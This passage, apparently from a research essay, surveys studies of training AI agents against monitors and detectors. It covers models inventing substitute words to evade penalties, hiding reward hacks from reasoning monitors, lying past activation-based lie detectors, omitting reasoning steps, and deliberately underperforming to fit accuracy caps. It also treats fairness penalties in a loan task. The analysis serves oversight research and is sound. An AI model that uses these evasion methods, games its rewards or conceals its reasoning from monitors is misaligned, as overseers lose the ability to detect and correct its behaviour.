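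In the successful run, the model replaced the listed words and answered 98% of problems correctly. The researchers then tested whether it still relied on the replacements. They wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using the model's substitute terms to record the same side for the first flip in every problem. Accuracy on 320 problems fell to 56% for one side and 55% for the other. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they wrote a neutral opening that recorded no side, so supplying an opening did not in itself reduce accuracy.

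A fixed entry is right about half the time, and each later flip builds on the one before, so a model that relied on every entry would score about 50%. If accuracy stayed at 98% when the entries were correct, a score of 55% or 56% means the model recovered from a false entry only about one time in eight. This is good evidence that the model was still tracking the coin in its written reasoning, in a form the program did not detect.

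Only one of three runs got that far in six hours of training, even though the researchers had adjusted the reward and other settings to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when the prompt supplied a substitute vocabulary or when the researchers inserted ready-made, high-scoring answers into the training batches. Both results suggest that the hard part was finding the hidden route.

Farquhar and colleagues had a similar experience with an auction environment, which they describe in an appendix. Two bidding agents tried several ways of sharing their private price limits and earned more when they shared them, but never settled on one method. The agents faced no penalty that they could avoid by hiding, and the researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. Still, teams that want to study hiding tend to adjust an experiment until hiding appears, so the successful runs are a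 poor guide to how often it would appear by default.

Lengthening the list of penalized strings did not solve the problem. In the multiplication task, the researchers penalized first one symbol, then seven strings, and finally about 70 synonyms obtained from another language model. Each time, the model found an expression outside the list. The three training runs took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes, so making the list about 70 times as long less than doubled the time the model needed. The longest run cost about $15 at the researchers' rental rates. The substitutes evaded a program that matches strings, but the researchers found them easy to interpret, and a person reading the working would probably have followed it.

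Another task tested whether the habit extends to words that were never penalized. A seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story know or believe, and it lost reward for using the characters' names in its reasoning. It came to use names less and substitutes more, both for the penalized names and for names that had never appeared in training. Accuracy dipped when the names had almost disappeared, then recovered as substitutes replaced them. A penalty on one set of terms can therefore change how a model writes about things the designer never meant to penalize.

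At first, the researchers added the task score and the penalty together. The model responded by writing random words that contained no names and giving up on the questions. The researchers then replaced the sum with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. In the coin task, the deduction for short responses served a similar purpose. Hiding appeared after the researchers had blocked easier ways of avoiding the penalty. If a designer leaves those ways available, the agent may become useless instead of secretive.

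The evidence from the story task is in one respect weaker than that from the coin task. The researchers identified the substitutes by reading the model's reasoning, and some of what they counted could pass for ordinary writing. Because they ran the overwriting test only on the coin task, it is less certain that the substitutes in the story task had any function. In early runs, an instruction about the format of the final answer also influenced which substitutes the model adopted, so a prompt can evidently make one way of hiding easier to find unintentionally. The researchers removed the instruction after discovering this.

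### Misbehaviour that continues after the model stops mentioning it

These programs penalized words that were harmless in themselves. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, studied reasoning about behaviour that a designer does want to stop. According to *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, they found that penalizing a model for mentioning a particular reward hack made the mentions disappear from its reasoning while the hacking continued. The model could in principle have abstained by attempting the task as intended. How much reward it would have lost by doing so depends on how often an honest attempt earns as much as the hack. The finding does not show how the model continued to reason about the hack. The remaining text may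 have carried that reasoning in another form, or the model may have worked it out internally without needing any particular words. An overwriting test like the one in the coin task could help to distinguish these possibilities. In either case, the designer can no longer rely on the written reasoning for a warning.

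## When detection penalties produce abstention instead

Agents don't always learn hidden use, even when it earns the highest reward. An agent may discover it late or never, and can abstain for a whole training run. Some teams have also trained models against detectors and ended up with models that mostly behaved as intended. A designer who gets this result needs to know why. More training should not undo abstention that earns the most reward, but it might if the agent abstained only because it had not yet found anything better.

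### Abstention as a stage of training

Take the loan example with a penalty of 0.5 and count one unit of reward per matched answer. Open use then earns 0.525 on average, abstention 0.695 and hidden use 0.94. Suppose that the agent starts by using nationality openly in 90% of cases, abstains in 9.99% and hides its use in 0.01%. Suppose also that each behaviour's share grows as

starting share × exp(reward × t),

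rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Here t is the amount of training, in arbitrary units. As in policy-gradient training, behaviours that earn more than the agent's current average spread.

| t | Open use | Abstention | Hidden use | Summaries that raise an alarm | Matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 86% | 97% |
| 13 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 47% | 85% |
| 20 | 21% | 70% | 9% | 21% | 79% |
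| 28 | 4% | 49% | 47% | 5% | 83% |
| 40 | 0.05% | 5% | 95% | 2% | 94% |

Abstention becomes more common than open use at about t = 13, because ln(0.90/0.0999) divided by the reward difference of 0.17 is 12.9. Hidden use becomes more common than abstention at about t = 28, because ln(0.0999/0.0001) divided by the reward difference of 0.245 is 28.2. Between these two points, abstention is the most common behaviour, even though its reward is never the highest.

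A designer who stopped at t = 20 would see that alarms had fallen from 86% to 21%. Matched answers would have fallen from 97% to 79%, apparently toward the 70% expected under abstention, so the penalty would seem to be working. Soon afterwards, matched answers start to rise again while alarms keep falling, because hidden use is replacing abstention.

If hidden use starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero because it grows only by multiplication. By t = 40 the agent abstains in 99% of cases. The monitor raises alarms on about 2% of summaries, the same rate as when hidden use dominates, but the agent matches only 70% of the answers, compared with 94% in that case.

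Between these two cases, the starting share of hidden use mainly affects when it takes the lead. Each tenfold drop in that share delays this by about 9.4 units, so a behaviour that starts at one in ten million takes the lead at about t = 56. In practice, it might never appear. Wong and colleagues trained on 256 responses per step for 400 steps, about 102,000 responses in all. If its frequency stayed constant, a one-in-ten-million behaviour would appear in about one such run in a hundred.

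The formula treats the three behaviours as separate options, but they are not separate in a neural network. An agent that has learned to keep nationality out of its summaries has learned part of what hidden use requires, so training towards abstention may make hidden use more common than it was at the start.

### Runs that change late

Something close to this sequence happened in an experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the steganography paper that rebuilt the loan task. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. The model could see two tests and earned reward for passing them, whether it wrote a general solution or code that worked only for those two cases. The researchers used a third, held-out test to tell which it had written.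 A monitor read the model's reasoning and lowered the reward when it judged that the model was cheating.

For roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps, the model cheated less. It then returned to cheating, but the monitor no longer flagged its reasoning as suspicious. A team that stopped training at step 400 could have reported a success. The researchers had first trained the model on a few examples of cheating so that it would explore that option, which probably made the reversal happen sooner.

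Chance can also affect when cheating takes over. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a similar coding task and penalized it for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which they took as a sign of a memorised shortcut. In three runs that differed only in random seed, cheating took over at step 40 in one and at step 96 in another. In the third, it had not taken over when training ended at step 120, though 16% of that run's final programs cheated, compared with 88% and 94% in the other two. The median suspicion score at the end was zero in all three runs.

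A simpler version of the penalty gave an even less useful suspicion score. Cheating took over in one of its three runs, and that run had a lower average suspicion score than the two in which cheating stayed rare. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often cheating takes over, and Zhou and Tao do not claim that the better runs would have stayed that way. But no one could have told the good runs from the bad ones from the suspicion scores alone.

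More training does not always lead to more cheating. Wong and colleagues compared easy and hard problems on their coding task, without a monitor. A cheating solution always earned 3.5 points. By the reward they describe, an honest attempt at the start of training would have earned about 1.1 points on the hard problems and about 2 on the easy ones. Cheating took over in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones, and doubling the length of the easy runs barely changed the results. A more rewarding honest option can therefore keep an agent from adopting the highest-reward behaviour for a long time, though 800 steps are not enough to show that the effect is permanent.

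### Training against a lie detector

The most systematic test of when a detection penalty works concerns lying rather than the use of forbidden information. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it caught. These scores rank the outcomes in the same order as in the loan example.

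Cundy and Gleave imagine a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a pleasing lie when they don't realise it's a lie, while expensive reviewers spot lies and mark them down. The detector sends the answers it flags to the expensive reviewers. If it flags an honest answer, the reviewer clears it, so the answer isn't penalised and only the reviewer's time is wasted.

The dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each gives a model some background facts and a question, with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie says everything has been normal.

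The detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples and varied its threshold to get different detection rates. It caught about 68% of lies with false alarms on 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% with false alarms on 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant false alarms on over 10% of truthful answers.

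The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared two training methods. In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score best. The reward model is a second network trained to reproduce the reviewers' preferences. In off-policy training, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the data set, and its own answers are never scored.

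After on-policy training, the model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. In the second case, nearly all of the lies escaped the detector used in training. Deception rose abruptly to above 85% once the detection rate dropped below a threshold, given in the paper as about 70% to 75% in one place and about 60% in another. With off-policy training, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

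A company that wants few false alarms could easily end up on the wrong side of that boundary. At the threshold with one false alarm per thousand truthful answers, the detection rate is 68%, which is close to the point where on-policy training switches from producing honesty to producing lying.

Smaller versions of the model, with one and three billion parameters, also became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies. At lower detection rates, the results were too noisy to show whether model size mattered. Cundy and Gleave used only one data set, and they used a formula in place of human reviewers. The models had also received honesty training before the experiment, so a model more inclined to lie might need a better detector.

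### The detection rate that matters

If a detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average lie earns −1 × t + 2 × (1 − t), or 2 − 3t. A truthful answer earns 1, so training should favor truthful answers whenever t is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns 0.29, yet the model trained against that detector lied almost all the time.

The model could tell lies that were harder to detect than average. Suppose a detector always catches one kind of lie and always misses another, and 57% of the lies in the data are the first kind. Lies then earn 0.29 on average, but a model that tells only the second kind earns 2 every time. On-policy training finds these lies because it samples several answers from the model and reinforces the ones that score well. The one-third threshold still applies, but to the detection rate on the best-hidden lies the model has found. This rate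 is h in the payoff formulas, the alarm rate on hidden use. A test on ordinary lies measures something closer to d, the alarm rate on open use.

Wong and colleagues separated the two rates by comparing real monitors with simulated ones whose only errors were random. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, so the simulated monitors stay equally accurate however the model adapts. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

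Under the coding reward, a monitor with 90% accuracy is enough to make honesty score higher than cheating when the monitor's errors are random. A cheating solution earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor flags it, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages 1.55, or 1.25 after false alarms. Cheating would score higher if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%. Against real monitors, most of the researchers' runs ended in cheating. One language model used as a judge lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on the runs trained against it, and three other judges not used in the training lost 30 to 34 points on the same runs. A second judge may therefore share the weaknesses that the agent learned to exploit in the first.

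Cundy and Gleave's results suggest another reason why a high detection rate can produce honesty. The agent learns about undetected lies only through the reward model, and when the detector misses few lies, the reward model is trained on few examples of them. In a version where the researchers could check this, the reward model recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught 60%, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Part of the honesty may therefore come from the reward model's failure to learn which lies are rewarded. A better reward model should weaken this effect. In their experiments, when the reward model was trained on the exact scores, the agent switched to honesty only at a higher detection rate.

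The researchers also tried the ordinary detection penalty, which penalizes every answer that sets off the detector, including truthful ones, without any expensive review. Results were similar for detection rates from 50% to 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became common, lying increased again. One unusually dishonest run accounts for some of that increase, and the researchers call these results preliminary. Lowering a detector's threshold raises the false-alarm rate f along with the detection rate d, so truthful answers are penalized more often.

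Detection penalties have worked well in at least one recent case. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could edit the tests as well as the program. Passing the tests earned 1 point. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions cheated. They then subtracted a detector's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. With a weight of 2 or 10, cheating fell to between 1% and 5% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose from at most 8% of attempts to at least 27%. The model was also solving more problems, since the share of attempts that were honest and passed separate hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

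With smaller penalty weights, the models behaved much as the rewards would suggest. At a weight of 0.5, a cheat that the detector recognises with certainty still earns 0.5, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average when it passes about 30% of the time, and cheating stayed at 81%. At a weight of 1, a detected cheat earns nothing, so honest attempts earn more, but 30% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps were still cheats. Cheating disappeared when the researchers trained six of these models for longer, so stopping early would have understated the penalty's effect.

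The type of detector mattered even when the penalty was large. The successful detector read the model's activations while the model wrote code. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector that read only the words in the files, with a penalty weight of 10, the model learned to evade it. By step 240, the word-based detector ranked honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The activation-based detector, which was not part of the reward in that run, flagged 96% of the cheats.

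Reading activations is not sufficient either, because Wong and colleagues' models also learned to evade detectors that did this. Those detectors were trained on data from other tasks, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 133,000 examples of the same model doing the same kind of problem. When Wong and colleagues trained a detector on examples from the task itself, it suppressed cheating far better. A designer with many labelled examples of the agent's own forbidden behaviour can therefore suppress it much more effectively, but such examples are rarely available for hidden use.

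### Keeping the agent near its starting point

Many training methods already include a second penalty, which grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the starting model's. The technique is called *KL regularisation*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The agent maximises its reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily.

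When Cundy and Gleave used a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies with β below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β had much less effect. It had no significant effect on off-policy training.

The worked example helps explain the effect. In an idealised model, the best policy under KL regularisation gives each behaviour a share proportional to its starting share × exp(reward/β). This is the earlier growth formula with 1/β in place of t, so a β of 0.05 holds the loan agent permanently at the mix it reaches at t = 20, where abstention leads. Abstention leads for any β between about 0.035 and 0.077. Hidden use leads below that range, and open use leads above it because the starting model used nationality openly.

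KL regularization preserves whatever the starting model mostly did. It favored honesty in Cundy and Gleave's experiment because their starting model seldom lied. A lender whose starting model routinely mentions and uses nationality would need to train it to abstain by some other means, perhaps on example summaries written without access to nationality, before using it as the reference.

The deduction also limits what the agent can learn about the task, so developers have a reason to keep β small. Cundy and Gleave doubt that their default of 0.1 would be practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values. Zhou and Tao used 0.0001, a value at which earlier work had found cheating and evasion to be common. Their results might have looked better with a stronger deduction.

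Off-policy training limits exploration in a different way. The agent learns which of two existing answers the reviewers preferred, so it picks up the general mix of truth and lies in the preferred answers but has little chance to learn what the detector misses. At an 82% detection rate, the off-policy model lied in 15% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave note that on-policy methods usually give better results on ordinary tasks, so a designer who avoids them to limit exploration probably gives up some performance.

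### Passing on a fact and hiding a calculation

How easily an agent learns to hide its use of forbidden information also depends on what it has to hide. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared two skills. The first is passing on values the model has been given, inside text that looks like an ordinary answer to another question. The second is carrying out a calculation step by step inside such text, using what the model has already hidden as its working notes.

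With reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to pass on five given values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it had to calculate the values as it went, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. It got the first value right, but its accuracy was close to chance from the third value onwards. This suggests that the model worked out the first value or two internally and wrote them down, without using the hidden text to continue the calculation. In both cases, a second language model rated how suspicious the text looked, and higher ratings reduced the reward, so the need to avoid suspicion does not explain the difference.

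The researchers then trained models on finished examples, which removed the problem of discovery. The table below shows how many training steps five models needed to reach 95% accuracy on one of the tasks, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Passing on given values | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached in 10,000 (39% accuracy) |
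| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached in 21,000 (52% accuracy) |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden calculation is hard because the model has to read its last hidden value, update it, hide the new one and continue the visible answer, all while producing the same piece of text. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the one exception they found, a packing puzzle whose ordinary answers contain many arbitrary choices. On that puzzle, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 100% accuracy at hidden calculation in about twenty steps. A 397-billion-parameter model learned it even when it was rewarded only for the final answer, while the smaller model stayed at chance under that reward.

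In the loan task, the difficulty of hidden reasoning gives a lender no protection against hidden use of nationality. The sender reads nationality directly from the application, so it has nothing to calculate. It needs to pass on only one fact with two possible values, less than the five values the model in the experiment learned to pass on in about a hundred steps.

A designer has more protection when the agent can use the forbidden information only by writing out a long calculation, such as working through a year of bank transactions to infer an applicant's religion. But a sender that can do the calculation internally, or in notes that no monitor reads, only has to pass on the conclusion.

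Schulz and colleagues measured how easily models learn to hide information when researchers ask them to and reward each correct value. They did not measure how often a model would start doing this on its own. The largest commercial models in the study received instructions and examples but no training, so the results may underestimate what those models could learn.

### Leaving the reasoning out

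An agent that writes its reasoning and answer in one step can avoid a monitor more easily, by doing the incriminating part internally and writing less. Anwar and colleagues created a strong incentive for this in their study of reasoning monitors. They rewarded models for correctly solving simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and rewarded them more if a monitor that read only the reasoning predicted that the answer would be wrong.

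A three-billion-parameter model learned to get almost all its reasoning rejected, mostly by omitting steps. Its average response shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100. The model could not always do the missing steps internally, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. A seven-billion-parameter model in the same setting fooled the monitor almost every time without the same trade-off. When the researchers warned the monitor to expect missing steps, the larger model took much longer to succeed but still fooled it in 90% of cases.

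In the payoffs, c for omission was about 0.40 for the smaller model and much lower for the larger one. A test on a small model can therefore suggest that hiding isn't worthwhile when a larger model would lose little by it. The difference is clear on simple equations because the smaller model needed written steps to solve them. A decision based on nationality needs no written steps, so even a small model could leave nationality out of its reasoning without losing accuracy.

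Models' reasoning can become less informative about their cheating even without a penalty for detection. This happened in two of the study's other tasks, one in mathematics and one in translating theorems into formal language, when no monitor contributed to the reward. Adding the monitor to the reward made the reasoning even less informative.

Anwar and colleagues also tried to discourage omission by rewarding the model when its written reasoning made its own answer easier to predict. When they combined this reward with the monitor's penalty, the model stopped cheating over the course of training in the Python task, and cheating never became common in the mathematics task. In both tasks, an honest solution with an honest explanation could satisfy every part of the reward.

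In the equation task, the parts conflicted, and the five runs of the smaller model had different results. One stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly every equation. Three partly fooled the monitor and partly solved the task. The fifth, whose monitor had the warning about missing steps, wrote reasoning that the monitor could not follow and got most of the answers wrong. The extra reward did not discourage this strategy because that reward measures how well the model can predict an answer from its own reasoning, whether or not anyone else can read the reasoning.

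## Penalising outcomes

Instead of inspecting the summary, a designer can penalise the pattern of decisions that follows from it. In the loan example that pattern is a difference in how often the agent accepts Welsh and English applicants, so the reward could be

reward = accuracy − λ × gap.

Accuracy is the share of recorded answers the agent matches, the gap is the absolute difference between the two acceptance rates, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

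Rewording the summary no longer helps the agent. An agent that names the nationality and one that conveys it through tone receive the same penalty if they accept the same people. This makes the alarm rates d and h equal in the earlier payoff formulas, so hidden use earns c less than open use, where c is the accuracy lost to hiding. The summaries may not become more open, though. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded their agent for discussing nationality, it still left nationality out.

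### What the penalty does in the loan task

About half the applicants in the loan task are Welsh. The recorded answer is "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, so accuracy equals 0.5 + gap/2 for any agent that accepts the Welsh at least as often as the English. The reward is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 − λ) × gap.

| What the agent does | Accuracy | Gap | Reward at λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
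|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on nationality, openly or not | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abstains and decides on cash flow | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Accepts everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When λ is below 0.5, the agent does best by basing its decisions on nationality, and when λ is above 0.5, it does best by closing the gap completely, which it can do by accepting everyone. At exactly 0.5, both behaviours tie with abstention, so no value of λ makes abstention the single best behaviour.

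This result is extreme because the recorded answers coincide with nationality, so an agent cannot do better than chance without creating a gap between nationalities. The penalty works better on more realistic data, but an abstaining agent can still be outscored.

### How the penalty can create a reason to use nationality

Suppose applicants come equally from two groups, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second have high incomes. High earners repay 80% of the time and low earners 20%, whatever their group, and the agent gains a point for each correct prediction. Nationality adds nothing to a prediction based on income, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to use nationality. An agent that accepts exactly the high earners is right 80% of the time. It accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so it loses 0.2λ points for a gap it produced without using nationality.

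The agent can escape that penalty by starting to use nationality. If it rejects a sixth of the high earners in the first group and accepts a sixth of the low earners in the second, it accepts half of each group. Its accuracy falls to 74% and its penalty falls to zero. This scores higher than abstaining whenever λ is above 0.3. At λ = 1, for example, using nationality scores 0.74 and abstaining scores 0.60.

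An agent that could not see nationality would have to narrow the gap by giving income less weight, which isn't worthwhile until λ reaches 1.5. The penalty applies to correlation with nationality, and using nationality is one way to remove that correlation. So for any λ between 0.3 and 1.5, the penalty gives the agent a reason to use nationality that it would not otherwise have had.

The example reflects a general result. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the most accurate rule under a limit on the acceptance gap sets a separate threshold for each group. The way to shrink the gap with the least loss of accuracy is to reverse the closest decisions, accepting the strongest rejected applicants from one group and rejecting the weakest accepted ones from the other. To do this, an agent needs to know each applicant's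 group.

Deleting nationality from the application doesn't remove the incentive either, because the agent can look for substitutes. In a simulation by Lipton and colleagues, an employer had hired on work experience alone, and women averaged about 5 years of experience while men averaged 11. The researchers trained a model to reduce the hiring gap without using applicants' sex as an input when making decisions. It came close to equal hiring rates by using hair length, rejecting some short-haired women whom a rule based on experience would have hired and accepting some long-haired men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a similar model that equalises men's and women's chances by favouring applicants in academic sub-fields that more women have historically chosen.

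### Demographic parity and equalised odds

The gap in acceptance rates measures how far decisions depart from *demographic parity*, which requires the decision to be statistically independent of group membership. For an accept-or-reject decision, this means both groups must have the same acceptance rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed *equalised odds* as an alternative, which requires the decision to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must applicants who would default.

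Equalised odds is closer to a ban on use than demographic parity is, because it lets acceptance rates differ when repayment rates differ. An abstaining agent satisfies equalised odds if the permitted information is related to nationality only through repayment. Demographic parity is harder for that agent to satisfy, because its decisions must happen to be unrelated to nationality.

But abstention can also violate equalised odds. In the 60/40 example, the income rule accepts 86% of applicants who would repay in the first group and only 73% in the second. It also accepts 27% of those who would default in the first group and 14% in the second. Hardt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which repayment depends only on income, and note that the correction has to use group membership.

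Equalised odds also depends on a trustworthy record of outcomes. An agent that matches the record perfectly always satisfies it, even if the record is prejudiced. In the loan task, no English applicants are marked "accept", so there are none to compare with the Welsh applicants who are. A lender would need data on actual repayment.

Some idea of what these measures cost comes from the same paper's study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The researchers calculated a lender's profit under several rules, as a percentage of what it could earn by setting the most profitable cutoff for each race. A single cutoff for everyone, which is the nearest equivalent to abstention, kept 99.3% of the profit. Equalised odds kept 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. A lender who wanted only to stop using race would therefore give up far more than necessary by enforcing either measure. (The scores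 may themselves contain traces of race, so the single cutoff is not a pure case of abstention.)

### Why a more careful gap penalty doesn't identify use

Penalising only the part of the gap that exceeds what abstention would produce can still reward an agent that uses forbidden information as much as one that abstains. In the loan task, the allowed gap would be 0.4. With λ above 0.5, an agent that decides on cash flow then earns 0.70, the highest reward available. An agent that uses only nationality, accepting a random 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English ones, also has a gap of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.70, so it earns the same reward.

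Hardt and colleagues proved that the statistics can't always resolve this kind of ambiguity. They constructed two situations with the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best score adds group membership to a second feature, such as financial activity, while in the other it is income. Any penalty calculated from scores, groups and outcomes must treat the two scores alike, although only the first uses the protected attribute. Even with the individual features, a designer can't tell the situations apart without assumptions about what causes what. A designer could learn more by changing the nationality on an application and checking whether the decision changes, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

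### Equal totals and unequal subgroups

A group-level measure can also completely miss the use of forbidden information. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity on both even though it accepts no black women.

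The loan version of this rule would accept only Welsh women and English men. Changing the nationality on any application would reverse the decision, but the gap in acceptance rates between nationalities would be zero. The agent has no reason to learn this rule in the original task, where it would match only half the recorded answers. It might learn the rule if those answers were biased against a combination of attributes, such as English women, because it could then match many of them and balance its totals through its decisions on other applicants.

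This can happen even when no agent is trying to evade anything. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study found that common fairness algorithms often satisfied the constraint on each attribute separately while substantially violating it for subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

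A designer can extend the penalty to subgroups, but their number grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define more than 260,000 combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the data required grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups, so the main difficulty is computational. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is intractable in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods can often do it in practice. The researchers train a classifier against an auditor that searches for the largest violation, and the classifier adjusts to the subgroup the auditor finds. The designer still has to decide which subgroups count, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong and so could not satisfy a penalty covering every conceivable group.

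### Measuring the gap during training

Farquhar and colleagues trained on batches of 16. Suppose each batch contains eight applicants from each group and the agent accepts each applicant with probability one half. The true gap is zero, but the average measured gap is about 0.20, because chance differences in either direction count against the agent. The agent is therefore penalised as much, on average, as the income rule in the 60/40 example would be if the designer could measure that rule's gap perfectly. Reducing the average error to 0.02 takes about 1,600 applications.

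The noise favours agents that treat all applicants the same. An agent that accepts everyone has a measured gap of zero in every batch. In the 60/40 example with batches of 16, once λ exceeds about 1.2, accepting everyone earns more than the 74%-accurate rule that accepts half of each group.

This upward bias is a known problem with measures of disparity. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) develops a corrected estimate of how much a model's performance varies between groups. On a real dataset, differences that had appeared statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that overestimated disparities can prompt unnecessary adjustments that make a model worse for everyone. One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the gap's sampling variance from the squared gap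 and penalise the result. Some results will be negative, and a designer should leave them negative because rounding them up to zero brings back part of the bias.

Larger groups also reduce the noise, but they make the measure coarser. *EQPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for clinical models, sorted patients into four age brackets to keep enough people in each. Patients aged 52 and 74 fall in the same bracket, so comparing brackets would not show whether they were treated unequally.

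The designer must also turn a penalty on the batch into a reward for each decision. Deducting the same amount from all 16 decisions gives the agent little guidance, because one decision moves the gap by 0.125 while chance moves it by about 0.25. If the training method compares each decision only with others in the same batch, the shared deduction cancels out.

A more precise method penalises or rewards each decision for its own contribution to the gap. In the 60/40 example, accepting someone from the first group would lower the reward by 2λ, measured in matched answers, and accepting someone from the second would raise it by 2λ. Kearns and colleagues similarly translate their group constraints into penalties on individual examples. Such a reward explicitly encourages the agent to treat two applicants with the same income differently because of their nationality. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*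 (2026) instead applies group-fairness constraints while training the reward model. This avoids dividing a batch penalty among decisions, but scoring both groups equally accurately doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept them at equal rates.

Some outcomes arrive too late to be much use in training. In the credit-score data, a default meant failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. A lender that waits can observe defaults only among the people it accepted, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. The agent's decisions therefore determine which outcomes the designer can measure.

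An agent can also satisfy the measure while treating the groups unequally in another way. If the penalty counts only acceptances, an agent that also sets interest rates could accept both nationalities equally often but charge the English more. Even when acceptance is the only decision, Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity allows a lender to choose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. The agent no longer gains by hiding from a monitor, but a designer may have to look for this kind of unequal treatment instead.

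### Capping performance

Another outcome penalty applies to performance that looks too good to achieve without the forbidden information. In the loan task, no agent can average more than 70% accuracy without using nationality, so the designer could stop rewarding accuracy above that level. Over many applications, this cap reduces the average gain from using nationality to zero. In other tasks, the designer would have to estimate the highest accuracy possible without the forbidden information.

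When batches are small, an agent that decides on nationality still earns more than one that abstains, even with the reward capped at 0.70. The agent using nationality matches every answer and gets 0.70 every time. The abstaining agent matches more than 70% of the answers in some batches, where the cap cuts its reward to 0.70, and fewer in others, where it gets less, so its average falls below 0.70. With batches of 16 that average is about 0.65, so the cap reduces the advantage of using nationality from 0.30 to about 0.05.

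A designer could also deduct reward for results above the ceiling. The agent can then use nationality and make deliberate mistakes until its accuracy falls to 70%. Suppose an English applicant's income exceeds her expenses. An agent that abstains from using nationality and decides on cash flow would accept her, while one that decides on nationality and reverses a random 30% of its decisions would accept her only 30% of the time. Yet both agents have the same accuracy and acceptance rates.

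Training an agent to underperform deliberately also makes its scores a poor guide to what it can do. If the designer has set the ceiling too low, the same deduction discourages an honest agent from finding better ways to use income and employment history.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

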